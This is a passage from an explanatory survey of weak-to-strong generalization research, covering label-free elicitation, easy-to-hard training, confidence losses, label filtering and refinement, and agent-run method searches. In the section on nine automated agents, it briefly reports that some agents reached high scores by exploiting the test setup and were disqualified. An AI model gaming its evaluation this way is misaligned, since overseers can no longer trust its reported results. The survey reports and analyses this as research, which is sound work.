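The mathematical model in the same work represents pretraining as finding the direction in which the inputs vary most. This gives the student a useful starting point if the variation is strong enough to detect and the direction is close enough to the target. The theoretical guarantee covers only starting points within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the target, depending on the type of network, but starting points up to about 50 degrees away also worked in simulations. A random starting point in a space with many dimensions is almost always about 90 degrees from the target. In longer simulations,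 students that started close to the target quickly overtook the supervisor, but training on its labels then slowly pulled them back towards its level.

### Elicitation without labels

If the target is already the most salient concept, a trainer might not need labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It looks for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model. The score of a set is

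score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high if the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all reflect one concept. On its own, it can also be high if every example has the same label. The second term helps to prevent this with simple logical rules, for example that two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right.

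Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, shows the model the ones already labelled, and assigns the label the model finds most probable.
3. It changes labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. It keeps the result if the score has gone up. If the score has gone down, it sometimes keeps the result anyway, but less and less often as the search continues.

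The search can return to examples it has already labelled, so it usually recovers from bad initial labels. Even when all of them were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues compared models that learned from ICM's labels with models that learned from correct ones, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the others:

| Task | Correct labels | ICM's labels |
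|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem right? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The blog task is the most relevant to weak-to-strong training, because people are bad at it. Five annotators got only 60% of a test sample right, and their training labels were 53.8% accurate. Using those labels as examples brought out much less of the model's ability than ICM did. On a fourth task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for individual human annotators' labels.

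The researchers also trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of replies that ICM had labelled, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model for the larger Claude 4 Opus scored this assistant about as high on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. The assistant trained with ICM's labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

Robustness to noise does not explain these results. When Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped enough at random to match the accuracy of ICM's labels, models that learned from the flipped labels did substantially worse. This is compatible with the finding that students can learn the task despite random errors but not systematic ones. ICM's mistakes came from the student's own understanding of the task, so they left that understanding intact, while random flips can make a small set of examples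 confusing.

ICM fails when the target is not salient to the model. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt only asked the model to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. A language model can easily tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing in the prompt singled out that concept from all the others. A handful of labels would probably have been enough to do so.

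#### How much do the labels matter?

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods work nearly as well. They put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt. In the noise formula, such labels have r0 + r1 = 1, so they carry no information about the right answers. These prompts still recovered 53–93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. For choosing between replies, a single randomly labelled example came within 1 percentage point of correct labels.

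The examples presumably helped by showing the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer it. This makes weak-to-strong experiments harder to interpret, because a student can improve a lot after seeing weak labels even if the labels themselves contributed little.

Feeding the model's own predictions back in as examples, and correcting contradictions between them, recovered 83–100% of the gap. The researchers also had trouble with ICM itself. When they ran the published code on the reply task, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then collapsed to about 46%. They noticed two problems with the original comparison:

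- The prompts ended in a stray space, which may have made the untrained model look worse than it was. On the blog task, it scored about 75% in their tests instead of about 65%, so correct labels added only about 3 points.
- On the misconceptions task, the rule for contradictions used the true labels to decide which answers had to match. If a model was sure about one answer to a question, this could reveal whether the others were right.

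The label-free methods also stopped matching fine-tuning on correct labels when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples in the original experiments to about 30,000. Fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new. If so, a student's own knowledge can replace correct labels only when they elicit an ability the student already has.

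*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account of why label-free methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior over possible behaviours, so that the most coherent set of answers is also the one with the shortest description. Choosing that set guards against overfitting in the same way as preferring simple rules does. These methods use only the first term of the score from the first section, log (prior plausibility) + log (probability of the labels), so they cannot correct a prior that favours the wrong concept.

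### When something is more salient than the truth

The tasks in these experiments were easy cases because the truth was probably their most salient concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made datasets where this and two other convenient conditions no longer hold. They tested prompts with random or self-generated labels, and several kinds of probe. Some probes used no labels, such as contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives opposite, confident scores to "yes" and "no" answers to the same question. They trained another probe on correct labels for a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger.

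#### A professor's opinion

Most of the salience tests used Llama 3.1 8B. In one, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added a line in which a professor gives an answer that matches one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The professor's answer is useless as evidence because it is right half the time, but adding it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points.

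Less salient cues did less damage. Changing the punctuation of one solution changed most methods' results by less than 5 points, and rewriting it in the past or future tense changed most by less than 2. All three cues were equally unrelated to the right answer, so Canavan and colleagues think the cues' salience explains the difference.

The problem also occurs with naturally occurring cues. In a dataset of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct. Every method except one that combined many probes gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. In another dataset, the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, but most methods' answers matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better. Stating the desired concept plainly in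 the prompt was therefore not enough to ensure that a method selected it.

#### Rare cases and questions without answers

A trainer who wants to detect malicious code will probably have far more examples of harmless code than of malicious code. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with ten-command computer sequences, some of which download and run malware. They measured the chance that a method gives a random safe sequence a higher safety score than a random malicious one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75.

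The probe trained on number comparisons does not use those examples, so the imbalance could not affect it. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Even the higher score may overstate how well the probe detects malicious sequences. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a method could do better than chance by recognizing which model wrote the commands. Many methods did poorly even on balanced data. The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attributes this partly to salient features such as length.

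Imbalance in the training set did not always hurt performance. On the mathematics problems, two of the label-free probes did as well or better when every solution in the set was wrong, which surprised the researchers. The same two probes did significantly worse when every solution was right.

The third test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. The researchers measured this with

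relative confidence = (half the variance of the mathematics scores) / (variance of all the scores together)

The result is 50% if a method's scores have the same average and spread on mathematics answers and political claims, and it approaches 100% if the political claims all get scores near the middle. Every method got less than 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics answers well. The method that reused its own predictions as examples classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

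Combining probes, or mixing label-free training with training on easy examples, helped in some of these tests but not reliably.

These results do not show how a student would do after fine-tuning on weak labels, because Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and doing so might have helped them discount the professor. On the other hand, the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of each label-free probe's scale meant "true", an advantage a real trainer would not have.

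Weak labels could plausibly help with some of these failures. If fact-checkers mislabelled 30% of political statements at random, their labels on statements where political leaning and the facts conflict would still be evidence that the target is truth rather than political leaning, as in the example of safety and tidiness. The labels would not help if the fact-checkers' mistakes followed their politics, because the supervisor would then be relying on a misleading cue.

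### From easy examples to hard ones

Supervisors often make most of their mistakes on hard examples. A trainer could therefore use only easy examples, which have reliable labels, and rely on the student to apply the same concept to hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization.

Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones, using difficulty ratings based on how often people solve each puzzle. The maximum rating in the training set varied from 800 to 1,300. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they trained on, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 or above, they did no better than models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, adding harder examples generally improved accuracy even though every label was correct, but large models trained only on easy examples often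 did well.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reported better results. Their measure resembles PGR, but its baseline is the student without training instead of the supervisor:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

The share of the gap recovered is the accuracy gained by training on easy examples divided by the accuracy gained by training on hard ones, both measured on hard test questions. If a model gets 50% of these questions right without either kind of training, 58% after training on easy examples and 60% after training on hard ones, then easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

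On science, mathematics and trivia questions, Llama 2 70B usually recovered 70–100% of the gap, often from a prompt with only ten easy examples. Hase and colleagues also tried trivially simple examples in the right format. The results varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the model was not just learning the format.

Easy examples can be better than hard ones if their labels are more reliable. Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Once the error rates reached 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones, training on the easy questions gave better results on hard tests. But the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, while training on third-grade examples recovered 57%.

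More recent results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models instead of human ratings. They used a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and one whose ability is 2 units higher has an 88% chance. In one study, researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. The models improved mostly on levels close to the one they had trained on. On more distant levels, the gains were smaller, and some models did worse than before fine-tuning.

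Several differences could explain the disagreement:

- Hase and colleagues mostly used models that had only been pretrained, while Kordi and colleagues used models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. There was probably less left to elicit.
- A tenth of a dataset can be very small. For four of the six datasets, it was fewer than 135 examples.
- Kordi and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones. A model can gain little from easy examples and still recover most of the gap if hard examples would not have helped much either.

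In most cases, the correlation between human and model difficulty was also weak, absent or even negative. Human difficulty matters more for weak-to-strong training, because it determines which examples people can label correctly. A trainer who uses only examples that are easy for people might still cover a wide range of model difficulty, including many examples that are hard for models.

The training method seems to matter too. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 easy planning problems and found that every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved their performance on hard ones, with reinforcement learning working best. *MetaLint* (2025) trained models to find easily detected violations of Python style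 rules, then tested them on violations that are harder to detect. Training on comparisons between better and worse answers produced clear gains on the harder violations.

However, the planning models improved very little, or got worse, when the same procedure appeared in a different form than in training. A student may therefore extend a criterion to longer versions of familiar problems but not to problems that look different, and the hardest cases for human reviewers could well be unfamiliar in this way.

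Correct labels on easy examples also fail to rule out some alternatives to the truth. The number comparisons that Canavan and colleagues used don't mention professors, so training on them can't make a probe track the truth rather than a professor's opinion. The most salient cues misled the probe trained on these comparisons, along with other methods.

### Has the student already seen the answers?

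All the language models in these experiments were pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing before they were trained on any labels. People have written at length about science, ethics and good manners, often as questions and answers, so the models had in effect already received human supervision on these subjects. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage. Abilities learned in other ways, for example by reinforcement learning, might be harder to elicit.

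Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, results from studies that elicited knowledge with a few examples in a prompt may be the most optimistic. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had been trained on the test questions. Wen and colleagues say the data for their assistant was certainly not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining data, but this rules out only memorised examples. The pretraining data would still have included a lot of text about what makes a reply helpful.

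The objection may still apply to the blog task, even though people are bad at guessing an author's gender from a post and the model's ability is superhuman. The model could have learned the connection between writing and gender from pages that name the author, so the right answers may have been in its training text.

The photograph experiment in the first section, in which Burns and colleagues used AlexNet as the supervisor, is a more direct reply. The students were DINO networks, which had been pretrained without class labels, so nobody could have elicited the classes from them with a prompt. Even so, the smaller student recovered 57.8% of the gap to its ceiling and the larger one 41.5%.

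This shows that weak labels can elicit a concept that no one has named for the student. It only partly answers the objection, because the classes were everyday objects that people can easily tell apart in the pictures. AlexNet had also learned these classes from correct labels, and it got more than half of the test photographs right in a task with 1,000 possible answers. A closer test for language models would use a criterion that appears nowhere in their pretraining data. The experimenters would still need correct labels to score the student, and those are hard to find for anything people have never written about.

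## Can better training methods recover a signal that plain fine-tuning loses?

Plain fine-tuning can fail for two reasons. Sometimes the labels favour the target criterion, but training uses them poorly, for example by continuing until the student has learned the supervisor's mistakes. A better method can then help without new information about the target, although it still needs an assumption about which patterns to ignore. In other cases, the labels fit a rival criterion at least as well as the target. For example, if a reviewer passes every program with a hidden flaw, no training method can learn from those labels alone that the flaw matters. That information has to come from another source, such as the student's own knowledge, a second kind of judgement or some correct labels.

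### Letting the student disagree

The best-known method is the auxiliary confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues introduced in the founding paper. In plain fine-tuning on a yes/no task, training moves the student's probability of "yes" towards the supervisor's probability, w. The confidence loss moves it towards a blend instead:

training target = (1 − α) × w + α × h

Here h is the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1, and α is the weight it gets. The method works as follows:

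1. At the start α is 0, so the student learns only from the weak labels.
2. Over the first 20% of training, α rises steadily to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.
3. In each batch, the cutoff for rounding is set at the level where exactly half of the student's answers count as "yes".

Suppose the supervisor gives a true statement a probability of only 0.3, while the student gives it 0.6. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. If 0.6 is above the cutoff, h is 1, and with α at 0.75 the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training now pushes the student further towards its own answer.

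The same thing happens when it is the student that is wrong. The method therefore assumes that, after the first phase of training, the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. The cutoff also assumes that half of the correct answers are "yes", which was true of the language tasks because the researchers had balanced them. Without the cutoff, training would reinforce a student's drift towards answering "yes" to everything. Balancing the student's answers this way made a large difference in only a few settings, but simpler confidence terms did badly when one answer was much more common than the other. A trainer looking for rare malicious code would have to estimate its share from the weak labels, and the estimate would be too low if the supervisor missed some of it.

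This change of training objective raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the supervisor and student were furthest apart in size. The method often helped little when they were close in size, and for smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

The weak labels were the same with and without the confidence loss, so plain fine-tuning must have been wasting some of their signal. Part of the waste came late in training. When the gap between the models was large, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added about 15 percentage points of PGR under plain fine-tuning, but only about 5 under the confidence loss.

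Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from more conventional ways of keeping a model from fitting its labels too closely. They tried stronger penalties on the weights, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), smaller, restricted updates, and the noise-robust loss that Liu and colleagues later used for retraining on confident examples. Training only on the 5–20% of labels with the highest supervisor confidence helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate.

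The team had more success on chess puzzles with a chain of students. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on through two intermediate models to the final student. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students. The same method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Chess had the most to gain from replacing one large step with several small ones, because it was the only setting where PGR fell as students grew.

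### EleutherAI's mixed replication

EleutherAI tried the confidence loss with Llama 3 8B as the student and Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor. It did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets. If the two losses were equally good, the confidence loss would do better on at least 16 datasets about 1% of the time. But tests that also consider the size of the differences gave probabilities of 13.5% and 7.9%, so it must have done considerably worse on some of the other five. Burns and colleagues' results suggest only a small effect for models of these sizes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the large gain with GPT-4.

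EleutherAI's other experiments relied more on what the student already represented. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training examples, and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. Two rounds produced no consistent improvement. EleutherAI notes that, after many rounds, the student might converge on whatever concept is most salient to it, even if that concept is unrelated to the task.

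The researchers also trained simple probes to predict the weak labels from Llama's middle layer. They used the probes in three ways: to make the final predictions, to discard the 10% of labels the probe disagreed with most, and to replace all the labels. All three did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, apart from occasional improvements on single datasets.

EleutherAI's explanation is that ordinary training may already elicit nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. Another possible explanation is that the probes learned from the same weak labels they were supposed to check, so they could detect random errors that stood out from the labels around them but would tend to learn systematic ones.

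### Choosing which labels to trust

*Trust Functions* uses correct labels for a related task, which EleutherAI's filters lacked. A small neural network takes the supervisor's internal activations at the end of an answer as input and estimates the chance that the answer is right. The network learns this on a dataset with known answers, such as a general-knowledge exam, and then scores the supervisor's answers on other datasets. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

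The table compares this with training on equally many randomly chosen weak labels and on equally many correct ones. All figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly:

| Task and models | Supervisor | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2 1B → 13B | 43.1 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
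| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 4.3 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The paper reports "recovery", which measures progress from the untrained student instead of from the supervisor, as PGR does. The difference matters in the first row, where the student scored 73.8% before any training. By the paper's measure, training on random weak labels recovered only 12% of the available improvement, while training on trusted labels recovered 96%. The PGR for random weak labels would be 0.83.

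In the last row, the supervisor found the right move in only 6.9% of the test puzzles, yet about 95% of the labels that passed the filter were right. Students trained on these labels reached 44.1% accuracy, compared with 39.9% for students trained on correct labels. To find out why, the researchers kept the selected puzzles and replaced the remaining wrong labels with the official answers. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter selected. The filter favoured easy puzzles, but a random selection of equally easy puzzles with unfiltered weak labels did not help students of this size. The strong ceiling therefore depends on the choice of examples as well as the accuracy of the labels.

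The gains also accumulated along a chain in which each student supervised the next larger one. With filtering at every step, the final Qwen3 14B reached 48.2%, compared with 39.1% for a similar chain without filtering.

The method assumes that the supervisor's activations look similar when it is wrong on the familiar task and when it is wrong on the new one. The method worked between different multiple-choice tests, but much less well when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. For chess, the filter learned from labelled puzzles in the same collection as the unlabelled ones. The trainer must also be able to read the supervisor's activations, so the supervisor can't be a person.

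Even a perfect filter only removes misleading labels. If it discarded every program with a hidden flaw that the reviewer had marked as safe, the student would no longer learn to call those programs safe, but it would still have to work out from the familiar flaws that programs with hidden flaws are unsafe.

#### Agreement as a sign of reliability

A trainer with several supervisors can use their agreement to filter the labels. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) used this filter to train a process reward model, which judges every step of an argument, not only the conclusion. The arguments were about whether reducing the activity of one gene affects another.

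Six automatic supervisors labelled each step. Three were the same language model with different prompts. The other three were smaller models that tried to complete the argument from that step, and counted the step as good if enough attempts reached the correct conclusion. The majority verdict became the weak label. Chan and colleagues then gave each step one score for how much the six supervisors agreed on it and another for how much they agreed on the 20 most similar steps.

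In the test, the reward model selected the best of eight answers on a type of cell that was absent from its training data. Results are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number out of 100. Training on 100,000 arguments, chosen to balance reliable and unreliable steps, gave about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for all 351,000. Training on only the step labels that passed both checks, 62% of the total, gave about 64. Adding steps on which the supervisors disagreed, but whose neighbouring steps were clear, improved the result further.

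The smaller set was not always better. When a different model wrote the arguments, the student scored 70.6 with the full set and 68.4 and 69.7 with the two smaller sets. The method therefore reduces the amount of training data needed more reliably than it improves the student.

Both checks measure agreement, so a mistake that all six supervisors make on a whole group of similar steps would get a perfect score. Outside information protects against this, because the supervisors had the correct conclusion of every argument. The experiment is also only partly weak-to-strong, because the student had four billion parameters and the largest supervisor had 32 billion.

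### Asking the supervisor to compare

A supervisor who cannot write a good answer may still recognise one. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, use this second kind of judgement to repair the training data. Here the weak labels are complete answers, such as a solution to a mathematics problem. Each round of iterative label refinement has five steps:

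1. Split the answers into two halves and train one copy of the student on each.
2. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it did not train on.
3. Show the supervisor the old and new answers to each question and ask which is better.
4. Replace the old answer where the supervisor prefers the new one. In most experiments, at most 15% of the answers could change per round, with the most confident choices first.
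5. Train a fresh student on the revised answers.

The split matters because a student tends to repeat the mistakes in its own training examples. But splitting only helps with mistakes the student has memorised. If both halves contain the same pattern of errors, both copies can learn it.

Ye and colleagues reason that the data improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. For that to hold, the new answers must also be about as good as the old ones. Suppose only the new answer is right on 30 questions, only the old one is right on 20, and the supervisor chooses correctly 60% of the time. The round then fixes 18 answers and spoils 8. If the numbers were 10 and 40 instead, it would fix 6 and spoil 16.

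The usual way to use comparisons is to train the model on them directly. Ye and colleagues tested a common method for this, direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, with a penalty that holds the model close to its starting point. When the comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty let the model learn the supervisor's errors, and a strong one kept it from unlearning mistakes from its original training. DPO therefore added little or nothing to fine-tuning, and sometimes made results worse. Label refinement did better in all four settings, which covered mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. Each round of refinement starts from a fresh model, which can change a lot without carrying over earlier mistakes.

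The supervisor's comparisons were essential, and performance fell when some old answers were replaced with new ones without asking the supervisor. This fits EleutherAI's finding that students didn't improve when they relabeled their own data.

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with people, who had one or two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two answers. One participant, asked to explain the term "random forest", described an unmapped forest. Another then replaced this with the student's correct explanation of the machine learning method. After two rounds of 1,000 comparisons each, label refinement again improved the student more than DPO did.

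The results most resembled those from the simulations with *reliable* comparisons, so judging these answers was probably easy even under time pressure. The study therefore does not show what happens when comparing answers is also hard. For example, a reviewer who cannot see a hidden flaw in one program will probably also miss it when comparing it with another.

### Nine agents search for a method

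In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which AI agents searched for better training methods. The supervisor had half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat) and the student had four billion (Qwen3-4B-Base). The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their weakest results.

Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned. Those two had tried training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, elicitation without labels, and teaching the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Each started from a different rough idea, ran its own experiments and shared its results with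 the others. They had no correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR.

Wen and colleagues describe several of the agents' methods, which differ in where they get their extra information:

- One, with a PGR of 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to find a direction in the student's activations without labels. The weak labels showed which end of it meant "better", and labels that agreed with it got more weight. Further training then rewarded the student for confident answers that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places.
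- Another, at 0.75, trained on the half of the weak labels that best matched the student's representations, partly by checking whether similar examples had the same label. This removes scattered errors, but a systematic error also fits the student's representations well and could pass.
- A third, at 0.68, trained first on the labels about which the supervisor was most confident and then on all of them.

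The researchers also applied the agents' two best methods to new tasks. The top method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate for code. Some of the agents' other high scores came from exploiting the test setup, and the researchers disqualified the cases they detected.

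### Correcting labels with Bayes' rule

The method that the researchers tried on a production model had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiments. It treats each weak label as evidence from an unreliable witness and weighs it against the student's own opinion:

1. Before training, ask the student which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders. This gives a prior probability for each pair.
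2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of examples, depending on such things as how confident each model is.
3. Combine the prior and the weak label by Bayes' rule to get a corrected label.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, then repeat the estimates using the trained student's answers. The method does this twice.

Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. On pairs like this one, the supervisor chooses B 30% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. The odds are then

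A : B = (0.8 × 0.3) : (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.24 : 0.12 = 2 : 1

The corrected label gives A a 67% chance, so it favors the student's answer over the supervisor's. If the student had given A only 55%, the odds would be 0.165 to 0.27, and A's chance would be 38%. If the student had given A 50%, favoring neither answer, A's chance would be 33%. A weak prior therefore hardly changes the label, and in this example the student's answer replaces the supervisor's only if the student initially gives it a probability above 67%.

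The second step needs no correct labels, because it looks for the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable:

P(label A | x) = TPR(x) × prior + FPR(x) × (1 − prior)

TPR is how often the supervisor chooses A when A is better, and FPR is how often it chooses A when B is better. The method uses the noise formula with the student's opinion in place of the truth, so it assumes that this opinion is reliable on average. If the student preferred long replies regardless of quality, the calculation could treat the supervisor's correct choices of short replies as mistakes.

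The production trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and a dataset of preferences for helpful replies. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on the held-out test, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the first step, where the student's preferences between the two replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they only asked for a single-token answer, "A" or "B". Letting the model reason first might have produced clearer preferences.

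That is plausible, but they did not test it. The same result would occur if the model had not reliably learned which replies people would prefer, since no prompt could then make up for that. The trial is also weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's summary, the production test used the agents' most effective method, but according to the full account, it used the Bayesian method.

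### When correct labels choose the method

Wen and colleagues withheld the correct labels from the agents but used them to calculate every PGR the agents received. They acknowledge that, because the agents could make unlimited submissions, the test set was effectively a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. This makes a high PGR harder to interpret.

The simpler one is luck. Suppose 100 methods all produce students that are 80% accurate, and each is scored on 1,000 questions. If the measurement errors are independent, the best of them will score about 83% by chance. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 10 percentage points apart, those 3 extra points would add 0.3 to the PGR. Retesting the best method on new questions would reveal the error.

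Choosing a training method by its PGR also brings in information about the target, and using fresh questions does not prevent this. If eight methods each led the student to a different one of eight equally plausible concepts, picking the method with the highest PGR would supply all three bits needed to identify the target, even if the weak labels had supplied none. A high PGR would then show that the student can learn the target and that some method elicits it, but not that a trainer with only weak labels could have found that method.

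Older research on learning from imperfect labels had the same difficulty. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) compared three ways of choosing a method's settings, using clean labels, weak labels or random selection. Every method produced models more accurate than the weak labels when its settings were chosen with clean labels. Settings chosen with weak labels did no better than random ones, and the resulting models barely improved on the weak labels. Fine-tuning a model directly on those clean labels worked at least as well as the specialised methods. This may not hold when clean labels are very scarce, since Li and Cai showed that weighting supervisors can require far fewer clean labels than training a student.

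Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct labels many times, but they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. The confidence loss's best result comes from the held-out model, so it is more convincing than a score from the data used to develop the method.

A later project with automated researchers separates the two uses of correct answers more carefully. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents worked to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in small models, and tried to improve scores on one group of benchmarks. The researchers chose among the leading methods using another benchmark, hidden from the agents, and then tested the chosen method in simulated conversations that they had not used to choose it. The project did not use weak labels, but weak-to-strong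 experiments could divide their data in the same way.

That would give a fair estimate of how well a method works on tasks with known answers. For a task without known answers, a trainer would have to choose a method based on other tasks and assume that it also works on the new one. That assumption may be wrong if the supervisor makes different kinds of mistakes on the new task, or if the student favors particular answers less strongly, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the production trial.
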